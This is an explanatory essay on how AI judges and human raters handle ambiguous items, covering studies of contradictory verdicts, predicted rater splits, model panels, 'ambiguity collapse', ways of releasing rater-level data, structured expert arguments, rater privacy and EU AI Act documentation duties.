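The questions in GPQA and SimpleQA have accepted answers, so there should be little real conflict for a judge to report. A judge that both verified and refuted an answer was therefore usually contradicting itself. The larger models refuted 68 per cent of the GPQA answers (the sum of "refuted only" and "both"), although only half were wrong. Even if they refuted every wrong answer, they must also have refuted more than a third of the correct ones.

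The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o both verified and refuted 8 per cent of the GPQA answers with a short prompt, but 50 per cent with a longer one that required step-by-step analysis. The longer refutation prompt includes an instruction to construct scenarios in which the answer fails, while the matching verification prompt states that the goal is not to find fault. A judge that follows both will often find reasons to accept and to reject the same answer.

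Verdicts also varied with the company that made the judge. On SimpleQA with the longer prompts, the GPT models gave "both" for 59 per cent of answers, the Llama models for 53 per cent and the Claude models for 20 per cent. The Claude models gave "neither" for 30 per cent, while the GPT models almost never did. All the models judged the same answers, so these differences come from the judges.

The journal version treats "both" as a sign that the model is conflicted and "neither" as a sign that it lacks relevant knowledge. Two of the researchers' own examples of "neither" don't fit this well. A judge could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whether one counts indigenous peoples and Norse explorers. GPT-4o could neither verify nor refute the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart, which the researchers explain by noting that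 low doses protect some patients but can cause bleeding in others. Each claim has plenty of information for and against it, which Belnap would call "both". Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge's "neither" means evidence is missing.

An auditor can still use these labels to identify replies that people should review. If the judge labeled the 200 chatbot replies in the same proportions as on GPQA, it would leave 82 without a definite verdict, and the evaluators could send those to people. The remaining verdicts would probably be somewhat more accurate than usual.

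The labels are misleading if read as claims about the replies. Sixty of the 200 would carry the label "both", and an outsider might conclude that 30 per cent of the chatbot's replies are ambiguous. A name like "judge gave conflicting answers" would prevent some of that confusion. Publishing the prompts and all six answers per item would also help, since a majority of three doesn't show how often the judge's answers varied.

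Evaluators can measure how often a judge wrongly reports ambiguity by running it on items with obvious answers. If it gave "both" for 30 per cent of those items and for 35 per cent of the items that people find ambiguous, a "both" label would be only weak evidence that an item is ambiguous.

The journal version also describes a use in which contradictions are easier to interpret. The researchers gave a program 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines, including deliberately false rules, such as one that benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) are not addictive. The program inferred 712 further statements. GPT-4o's check of these exposed 92 contradictions, 25 of them about opioids that the rules classed as non-addictive. One side of each contradiction comes from the program and the other from GPT-4o, so an auditor can trace the contradiction to the rule behind it. But because the researchers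 planted the errors, the demonstration doesn't show how many real errors the method would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Predicting how people will split

Evaluators could instead ask the judge to predict how people would split on an item. The best systems in the 2025 contest did this after training on many raters' answers. Evaluators who use an ordinary model as a judge usually don't have such data.

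Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models that had no task-specific training. The tasks covered hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments, and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. The two main measures were the average gap between the share of people who chose a label and the share the model predicted, and the correlation between the human variance and the model's. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" answers.

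For the amateur reply, p is 0.6 and the variance is 0.24. A model that predicts a p of 0.4 gets the same variance, so it correctly predicts a close vote, but it predicts the wrong majority and its p is off by 0.2. Evaluators who only want to know which replies to send to people can still use the predicted variance.

Ni and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, built on the same underlying models. Developers train such reasoning models on problems with a single checkable answer. The table shows how often the first method in each row had the smaller gap, in a random sample and in a set of contested items where at least a third of raters dissented.

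| Comparison | Random sample | Contested items |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a percentage, against asking for the likeliest label ten times | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| Reasoning model, against ordinary model | 62% | 18% |
| Ordinary model told to reason step by step, against the same model answering directly | 72% | 70% |

The reasoning models did better on the random sample, perhaps because people mostly agreed on those items, so a confident prediction was usually right. On contested items they lost 82 per cent of the comparisons, and reasoning for longer brought no significant improvement. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one right answer makes a model worse at recognising several. Reasoning itself can't be the whole problem, since it helped the ordinary models. The table shows only how often each method won, which may exaggerate small differences, and the models date from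 early 2025.

Giving a model five worked examples, including one that people had disagreed on, usually reduced the gap on hate speech. It increased the gap in every comparison on chatbot helpfulness, the task closest to an AI judge's usual work.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Each model labelled each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Three to five people had also labelled each comment. The models' labels tended to vary more on comments where the people's labels varied more, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24. For RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on this dataset, it was 0.47.

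The researchers conclude that training on the task closes the gap and that model size does not. They may be right about training, but they apparently didn't exclude comments that RoBERTa had seen in training, so memorization may explain part of its lead. Their conclusion about size is stronger than the evidence supports, because all four of the other models were small or cheap versions.

The gap varied a lot between emotions. The models' predictions matched people's judgements fairly well on gratitude, where a comment often contains a word like "thanks", and badly on approval and realisation, where the reader has to infer what the writer meant. Condescension may well be difficult for models too, since the amateur reply contains no insulting word that names its tone. Adjusting the models' shares to fit a sample of human labels reduced the overall gap by up to 14 per cent, but the method that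 worked best for three of the models made Qwen's predictions slightly worse.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested three sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, which can process video, on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. They ran each model five times per post. People had disagreed most about whether a post was intolerant, whether it was meant to entertain, and whether it encouraged reflection. For those questions they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted share and the share among people, where lower is better.

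The medium-sized models did best on the intolerance question, where lower scores are better. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.17 against 0.31 for the 27-billion one, and the 7-billion Qwen scored 0.12 against 0.20 for the 72-billion one. But the largest Qwen was the best of its family on the other two questions, so larger models are not reliably better or worse.

The absolute scores are more worrying. Under Ruiz and colleagues' definition, a program that answered "50 per cent" for every post would score no worse than 0.25, because it could never be off by more than 50 percentage points. All six models did worse than that when judging whether a post was meant to entertain, scoring between 0.26 and 0.38.

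Both studies counted a model's answers over repeated runs, an approach that did badly in Ni and colleagues' comparison. A model that leans slightly towards "toxic" may answer "toxic" every time, just as ten hesitant people might all give the same answer. The low scores may therefore partly reflect this method, and asking for a percentage might have produced better ones.

### Disagreement between different models

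A panel of AI judges could also flag contested items by disagreeing. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers first tried to get variety from one model by having it imitate individual experts, using their writing and doctoral dissertations. The imitations varied little, while models from different companies disagreed much more. The researchers then had GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the three models disagreed, the less often their majority label was correct.

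So disagreement between models is a sign of difficulty, but not necessarily of ambiguity. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) connects this disagreement more directly to human disagreement. Thirteen models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had divided people. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with a person also fell, from about 0.89 on texts where two other people agreed to 0.66 where they didn't. The second result is weaker evidence, because another person's agreement would probably fall on those texts too.

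Newer models may not be much better at matching people on such items. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that rated code summaries, programmers' notes explaining changes, and the readability of code. They compared each judge's ratings with a human panel's pooled ratings, and each panel member's ratings with the pooled ratings of the other members. Overall, the best judges from the original studies agreed with the pooled ratings less than people did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than those older judges.

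An AI judge can look better than people on contested items simply because of how those items were chosen. GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people on the code summaries they disagreed about most, but when He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place, that person appeared to have the same advantage. A summary counts as contested because the panel members disagreed about it, so they necessarily agree poorly with one another, and anyone outside the panel looks better by comparison. An evaluator who saw only GPT-4-turbo's result could easily mistake this for skill at handling ambiguity.

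### Ambiguity collapse

All of these methods try to get a judge to express uncertainty. In ordinary use, a judge returns one label without showing how it interpreted the question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases where a word or phrase has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide what it means. In one of the paper's examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to comply with a state law that required it to find library books depicting "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model hides that.

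They describe nine risks at three levels:

| Level | Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop weighing the possible meanings themselves |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | People get less practice at reasoning through hard cases |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | Model developers, and not publicly accountable people, settle what a term means |
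| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Users don't see the other readings, or that a case was borderline |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The model applies its own values and the result looks neutral |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | Later users inherit the model's reading as the standard one |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Many models settle a term in the same way |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups use one word for different things, or lose a vague word that helped them cooperate |
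| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | People become less able to leave a question open |

An AI judge that labels the amateur reply "toxic" has to decide that condescension counts as toxicity. Evaluators who see only the label may mistake that decision for a neutral application of their instructions (normative smuggling). If someone then uses the label as the gold label in a benchmark, other systems will lose marks for interpreting "toxic" differently (interpretive lock-in).

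Detailed instructions reduce ambiguity but don't remove it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a rubric that OpenAI wrote for an AI judge of political bias. The rubric relies on terms like "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions understand differently. Defining those terms would help, but borderline cases would remain, as they do for human raters.

People settle ambiguous terms all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't object every time a model does. They think models deserve special concern because one model can apply its reading at enormous scale, users tend to treat its output as final, and there is often no procedure for appeal. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often collapse occurs or how much harm it does.

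The answer format probably affects how often an AI judge reports ambiguity. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) describes models that could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions. For most of these models, the most common disagreement with a human annotator was that the model chose this option and the person took a side. The models also showed uncertainty about the same aspects of the opinions as people did. An AI judge may always commit to an answer because it has no other option, but it may overuse an option like "Unknown" when given one.

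### Which remedies researchers have tested

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose remedies but do not test them. Developers could train models to list the possible readings of a question or ask which one the user means, and could sometimes reward models for declining to choose. Chat interfaces could show several interpretations side by side. When a request leaves details open, the system could let the user choose them instead of filling them in without telling the user.

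Two of their proposals would suit AI judges particularly well. Evaluators could give the judge several paraphrases of the same policy and send an item to a person whenever the verdicts differ. They could also ask the judge whether a new item is more like an example the policy allows or one it prohibits, as a court compares a case with precedents.

The paraphrase method resembles the panels of different models, for which there is some evidence. But Allen and colleagues found that changing the prompt had a large effect on questions with known answers, so different verdicts might show that the policy is unclear, or only that the judge is sensitive to wording. Evaluators could find out which by checking whether people also consider the flagged items borderline.

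Judges, like human raters, can all make the same assumption, and neither paraphrases nor panels will reveal it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that such agreement can create a false consensus. Evaluators therefore need people to check some of the items the judges agree on. Ten people could give response sets for 40 randomly chosen replies out of the 200. Comparing these sets with the judge's labels would show how many ambiguous replies the judge missed and how many of its warnings were false.

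## Whether an outsider can check and use the record

Evaluators can go back and ask a rater or an AI judge why they hesitated, but an outsider has only what the evaluators release. A carefully designed annotation scheme therefore doesn't help an auditor if the evaluators publish only one column of the resulting data.

### Three releases of the toxicity data

The evaluators could publish the 200 chatbot replies with gold labels only, with all ten raters' answers, or with the answers and the reasons for them, as in the ten-row record for the amateur reply. The table shows how each release does on the three tests of an auditable score.

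| Release | Trace the 15 per cent to judgements | Recompute it | See why contested replies were decided as they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels only | To replies but not to raters | Only by adding up the gold labels | No |
| All raters' answers | Yes | Yes, and under other rules | No, though patterns give clues |
| Answers with reasons | Yes | Yes, and separately for each cause | As far as the stated reasons are true |

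An auditor who has only the gold labels can read the 30 replies labelled toxic and disagree with some of the labels. She can also pay new raters to judge all 200 replies. If the new panel labels 9 per cent of them toxic, she knows that the two panels differ, but not whether the original raters were stricter or the 12 close votes happened to go the other way.

With all ten answers, the auditor can apply the seven-vote rule herself. If each rater keeps the same code throughout the record, she can also recount the votes without particular raters. Suppose the same two people voted "toxic" on all 12 close replies. Without them, each of those votes is a four-to-four tie, so 6 of the published 15 percentage points depend on those two people.

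The recount is accurate only if the file distinguishes a "no" from a blank. Suppose two of ten raters skipped a reply and six of the other eight called it toxic. That is 75 per cent, enough under a rule that requires 70. If the evaluators stored the two blanks as "no", the share would fall to 60 per cent and the reply would count as non-toxic. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* therefore recommends keeping explicit markers for missing answers, along with each rater's original labels and persistent anonymous code.

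If the auditor also has the raters' reasons, she might find that several raters chose "message missing" on 5 of the 12 close replies. She could then ask the evaluators to show raters the users' messages for those five and collect new votes. If the raters then judged all five replies non-toxic, the toxicity rate would fall to 12.5 per cent. But she couldn't learn from any release whether condescension ought to count as toxic. If the evaluators settled close votes in a meeting, they would also have to release the reasons for the outcome, because the raters' own reasons don't explain why one side won.

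### What researchers publish

Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, surveyed datasets for legal machine learning and found that all of them had removed every trace of disagreement between raters, even though much of a court's work is settling disputes over what a text means. The publications often gave little information about how the original answers became the gold labels. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024) reports that Braun's survey covered 29 publications, with average agreement of 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and about 0.68 on both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. So the raters had disagreed fairly often, but users of the datasets couldn't see where.

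The EU legislation study published its guidelines and its agreement scores from before and after raters revised their labels. Before revising, the raters learned where they had disagreed but didn't see each other's answers. Agreement on the text of exceptions rose from 0.61 to 0.79, while agreement on the consequences in "if-then" rules fell from 0.59 to 0.57. A reader who saw only the later scores couldn't tell that revision had improved agreement on exceptions but not on consequences.

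Some recent datasets include the raters' original labels as well as the final ones. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, includes those of all twelve raters. The paper gives two figures for how often the raters were unanimous on whether a passage was a claim, a premise or neither: 30.9 per cent in the text and 29.3 per cent in a table. Anyone can check which is right by counting the released labels.

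*ANNOTARES* (2026), a dataset of German statutes, reports that in 84.4 per cent of cases the raters' annotations were identical or differed only through trivial errors, such as misplaced punctuation. This figure combines the two groups, so a reader would need the original annotations to separate them.

*Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* describes a dataset of greenhouse gas emissions. A second file documents each labelling step, first by a language model, then by non-experts, and then by two groups of experts. The experts could mark an entry as unresolvable but never did, which is less surprising for emission figures than it would be for toxicity.

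The datasets closest to the toxicity example are those for hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 of them and counted how their makers dealt with conflicting answers:

| Method | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 48 |
| Additional raters from outside the original group | 27 |
| Dropping items on which raters disagreed | 9 |
| Discussion meetings | 8 |

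A few others set a different threshold for a positive label or counted ties as positive. The label "hateful" can therefore mean that most raters chose it, that enough chose it to meet a different threshold, or that someone brought in later decided. For 23 of the datasets, the makers gave no definition of hate speech, and for 78 they didn't describe the raters' demographics. *Toxic language detection* (2023), a review of Arabic datasets, found only six that include every rater's labels.

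The broadest recent survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers across NLP, published between 2018 and 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| The guidelines themselves | 34.1% |
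| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

An outsider can usually learn how big a project was, but can see the guidelines in only about a third of cases. Throughout the period, papers that use raters to evaluate AI models gave less detail than papers that build datasets. Reporting did not suddenly improve when NLP conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

These percentages are less certain than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details from the papers, and it matched the agreed human labels about as well as two people matched each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 against 0.59). But the people agreed less on whether guidelines were available than on clear facts such as pay, so the 34.1 per cent is a rough figure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also used keywords such as "human evaluation" to select papers, which may favour authors who describe their raters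 carefully, so the true rates could be lower.

### Arguments that a computer can count

An auditor can use reasons more easily if she can count and compare them, which is difficult with free text. In *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues built a form that ties each expert's reason to a guideline rule and to the evidence for applying it. They used it for sleep recordings, in which technologists label each 30-second stretch as wake, REM sleep or one of three other sleep stages.

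The researchers first broke the standard scoring manual down into 36 rules with 52 conditions. An expert who disagrees with a colleague then does the following:

1. Choose a label for the stretch.
2. Select the rule that supports it.
3. Mark each of that rule's conditions as "no", "unlikely", "likely" or "yes".
4. Add a comment if the rule doesn't say enough.

The form displays a warning if the expert cites a rule but marks its conditions as unmet.

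In the researchers' illustration, expert A labels a stretch as wake, citing a rule that applies when a brain rhythm called alpha is absent and the person is blinking. She is sure that alpha is absent and thinks blinks are likely. Expert B labels the same stretch as light sleep, under a rule that applies when weaker, mixed activity has replaced alpha for more than half of the stretch. He is sure that this condition is met.

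An auditor can see that A and B largely agree about the alpha rhythm, so the dispute must be about something else. But the auditor can't tell whether B saw blinks too, because the form covers only the conditions of the rule that an expert cites, and B's rule doesn't mention blinks. If he did see them, the manual's editors need to decide which rule takes priority, and if he didn't, the two experts see different things in the recording.

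Evaluators with a short toxicity policy could avoid that problem by asking every rater about every condition. A rater might cite the rule on condescension, mark "talks down to the user" as "yes" and mark "would drive the user away" as "unlikely". These answers show which facts the rater relied on, which storing only "rule 4" with the label would not.

Schaekermann and colleagues tested the form with 18 sleep technologists in six panels of three. Three panels used the form and three wrote free text. Each panel judged one person's recording. Its members first labelled the recording separately, then took turns going through the disputed stretches, and each could see the others' labels and reasons.

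| | Before discussion | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the form | about 63% | about 86% |
| Agreement with free text | about 66% | about 83% |

The trial can't show which format works better. All three panels with the form judged recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, and all three free-text panels judged recordings of healthy people, so the difference may come from the recordings. The trial does show that experts can give many structured reasons and still resolve many of their disputes.

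More than 2,000 of the structured reasons cited a single rule, and fewer than 3 per cent cited two. Perhaps one rule usually decides a case, or perhaps the experts stopped adding rules once the form let them continue. Experts who cited rules about certain brain-wave patterns, such as trains of sleep spindles, were more likely to change their label, so an auditor might check how the manual defines those patterns. However, all of the structured reasons came from nine people, so the statistics are less reliable than the number of reasons suggests.

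The method takes a lot of expert time and requires guidelines that everyone already accepts. Sleep technologists have a standard manual, but toxicity evaluators would first have to write one.

### Marking the law as contested

A well-documented test set doesn't help a user who receives a confident answer to a disputed question. In *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, Nanda, Marcos and Veiga (2026) argue that legal AI should report when the law doesn't settle a question. Their example is three biodiversity treaties that overlap where companies and researchers collect genetic material from the sea. A language model will usually present one reading as settled.

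They would have a system give one of three kinds of output. When the provisions agree, it gives a definite answer. When treaties impose different requirements on the same party, it sets out the competing obligations and marks the law as contested. When it may have missed something, it warns that its list is incomplete. The last two roughly correspond to Belnap's "both" and "neither".

In one example, researchers collect samples from a country's coastal waters and from the high seas, guided by an Indigenous community's knowledge. A company later uses the data to develop a product. The researchers clearly have a duty to give notice before collecting on the high seas. But it is contested whether the community is owed a share of the benefits from the high-seas material, because one treaty's rule on traditional knowledge doesn't extend beyond national waters and another treaty doesn't settle the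 question.

Nanda and colleagues tested only how well four language models retrieved relevant provisions from a set of 377, for 15 questions. Of the provisions the best model returned, 77 per cent were relevant, but it found only 53 per cent of the relevant provisions. The study did not test whether a system can choose the right kind of output, or whether lawyers make better decisions with it.

That second figure is a serious problem for the proposal, because a system can report a conflict between two provisions only if it finds both. If it found each one 53 per cent of the time, independently, it would find both only 28 per cent of the time. When it found just one, it might present a contested question as settled. The models also tended to miss provisions where the treaties interact in complicated ways, which is where conflicts are likely. Nanda and colleagues suggest following the treaties'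 cross-references to detect gaps, but they haven't tested that either.

The same idea could apply to test sets. If qualified lawyers disagree about a question, its gold label could be "contested", and a system would get credit for giving that answer. An auditor would then need the competing readings as well as the label to check that the question really is contested.

### How developers could misuse the extra labels

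A vague category can hide a bad result. If the chatbot's developer runs the evaluation and labels the 12 close replies "unclear", it can announce a toxicity rate of 9 per cent. If it drops those replies, the rate is 18 out of 188, or 9.6 per cent. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but neither counts any of the unclear replies as toxic, and those are the replies a critic would most want to read.

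The developer should therefore report both 9 per cent, which counts unclear replies as harmless, and 15 per cent, which counts them as toxic. The second chatbot, whose raters rarely split, stays at 12 per cent either way, so neither company can claim to be safer without defending how it treats unclear replies. Reporting both figures also makes it harder to hide toxic replies by labelling them unclear, because doing so reduces the lower figure but leaves the higher one unchanged.

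A developer could also wait for the scores before choosing the rule that turns "unclear" into pass or fail. Irvin and colleagues published their comparison of five such rules on chest X-rays, but a company could try all five and publish only one result. If its own limit were 10 per cent, the chatbot would fail by majority vote and pass under the seven-vote rule. Wang and colleagues found enough variety among hate speech datasets that a company could cite a precedent for several rules.

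The remedy is for the developer to fix the rule before anyone collects labels, by depositing a dated document with an outside party that states the threshold and how it will count ties, blanks and unclear replies. The developer can still change the rule later if it also publishes the result under the old one. Fixing the rule in advance offers less protection when the developer already knows from earlier tests which rule suits its chatbot, so it should report both readings anyway.

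Labels can also change after the first scores come in. In *Annotators-in-the-loop*, Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023) had nine lawyers label the sections of 50 Italian court judgments and let them revise their own work. The researchers saved periodic copies of the database to measure how much of their earlier labelling the lawyers kept. Dated copies like these would let an auditor check whether a developer's raters became more lenient after the first toxicity rate was known.

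Publishing each rater's answers can also reveal who the raters are, even if their names are removed. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) argues for publishing rater-level labels, partly because they help researchers train models that represent individual raters. In data the paper analyses, only one rater had a non-binary gender identity. A colleague who knew that this person had taken part could look up every answer they gave.

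The risk grows quickly as the dataset describes raters in more detail. Two genders, four age groups, five ethnic groups and three levels of education make 120 combinations. If 100 raters were spread over them at random, about 44 would be the only person with their combination. Their answers might reveal views on religion or politics, and their written reasons could reveal more.

Evaluators can identify raters by random codes that appear in no other dataset, and publish a demographic combination only if, say, at least ten raters share it. They can keep finer details and any written comments for auditors who sign a confidentiality agreement. These limits make it harder for the public to study small groups and combined effects of ethnicity and gender, like those Homan and colleagues found in DICES. The public also has to rely on the auditors' account of evidence it can't see. Kunilovskaya and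 colleagues want papers to describe raters more fully, but they also warn against collecting sensitive details that a study doesn't need.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Most of these safeguards are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to follow suitable practices for managing training, validation and testing data. These practices must cover annotation and labelling, and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

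Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe, where relevant, the labelling procedures for the training data. The documentation must also cover the testing data, the metrics and the test reports, which someone responsible has to date and sign. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Article 74 gives regulators full access to the datasets themselves where they need it for their work.

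These provisions don't expressly require a provider to keep individual raters' answers or mark items as ambiguous, and they don't require it to publish the labels. A provider might well comply if it deleted those answers and described its majority rule in a paragraph, but a regulator with full access to its datasets would then find only gold labels.

Under the original law, these duties were to apply to uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as toys from August 2027. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

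An ordinary chatbot would usually not count as high-risk. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have separately had to document their training, testing and evaluation results, and to give regulators that information on request. Annex XI, which lists what they must document, mentions how developers curate data but not how they label it.

Nanda and colleagues argue that marking contested law would also help meet the Act's requirements on transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). It might, since a person can supervise a system better when the difficult cases are marked. But neither article specifically requires a system to mark them.

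### No comparison of audits with and without the record

The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies gave one group of auditors the gold labels and another the full record, then compared how many problems each found. Schaekermann and colleagues measured whether experts came to agree, and Braun examined what dataset makers publish. The claim that richer labels make a score easier to audit still rests on reasoning about what an auditor could do with those labels.

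The closest thing to a test is Kunilovskaya and colleagues' check of their AI extraction. Twelve researchers read papers and tried to establish how the raters had worked. Pairs of them gave the same answer 79 per cent of the time, and agreed least where the papers were vague. They dropped 20 of the original 61 papers, either because they couldn't settle how many annotation tasks a paper contained or because it was too complicated. The work cost about €6,300, or roughly €150 for each of the 41 remaining papers. This suggests that poor documentation makes an outsider's job slow and uncertain, but nobody repeated the exercise with fuller records.

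Fuller records could also make an audit worse. If ten raters each give reasons for their labels on 200 replies, the record has 2,000 entries, which would take more than eight hours to read at 15 seconds each. An auditor with one day might find more mistakes by reading the replies themselves. She might also trust a weak label because it came with a plausible reason.
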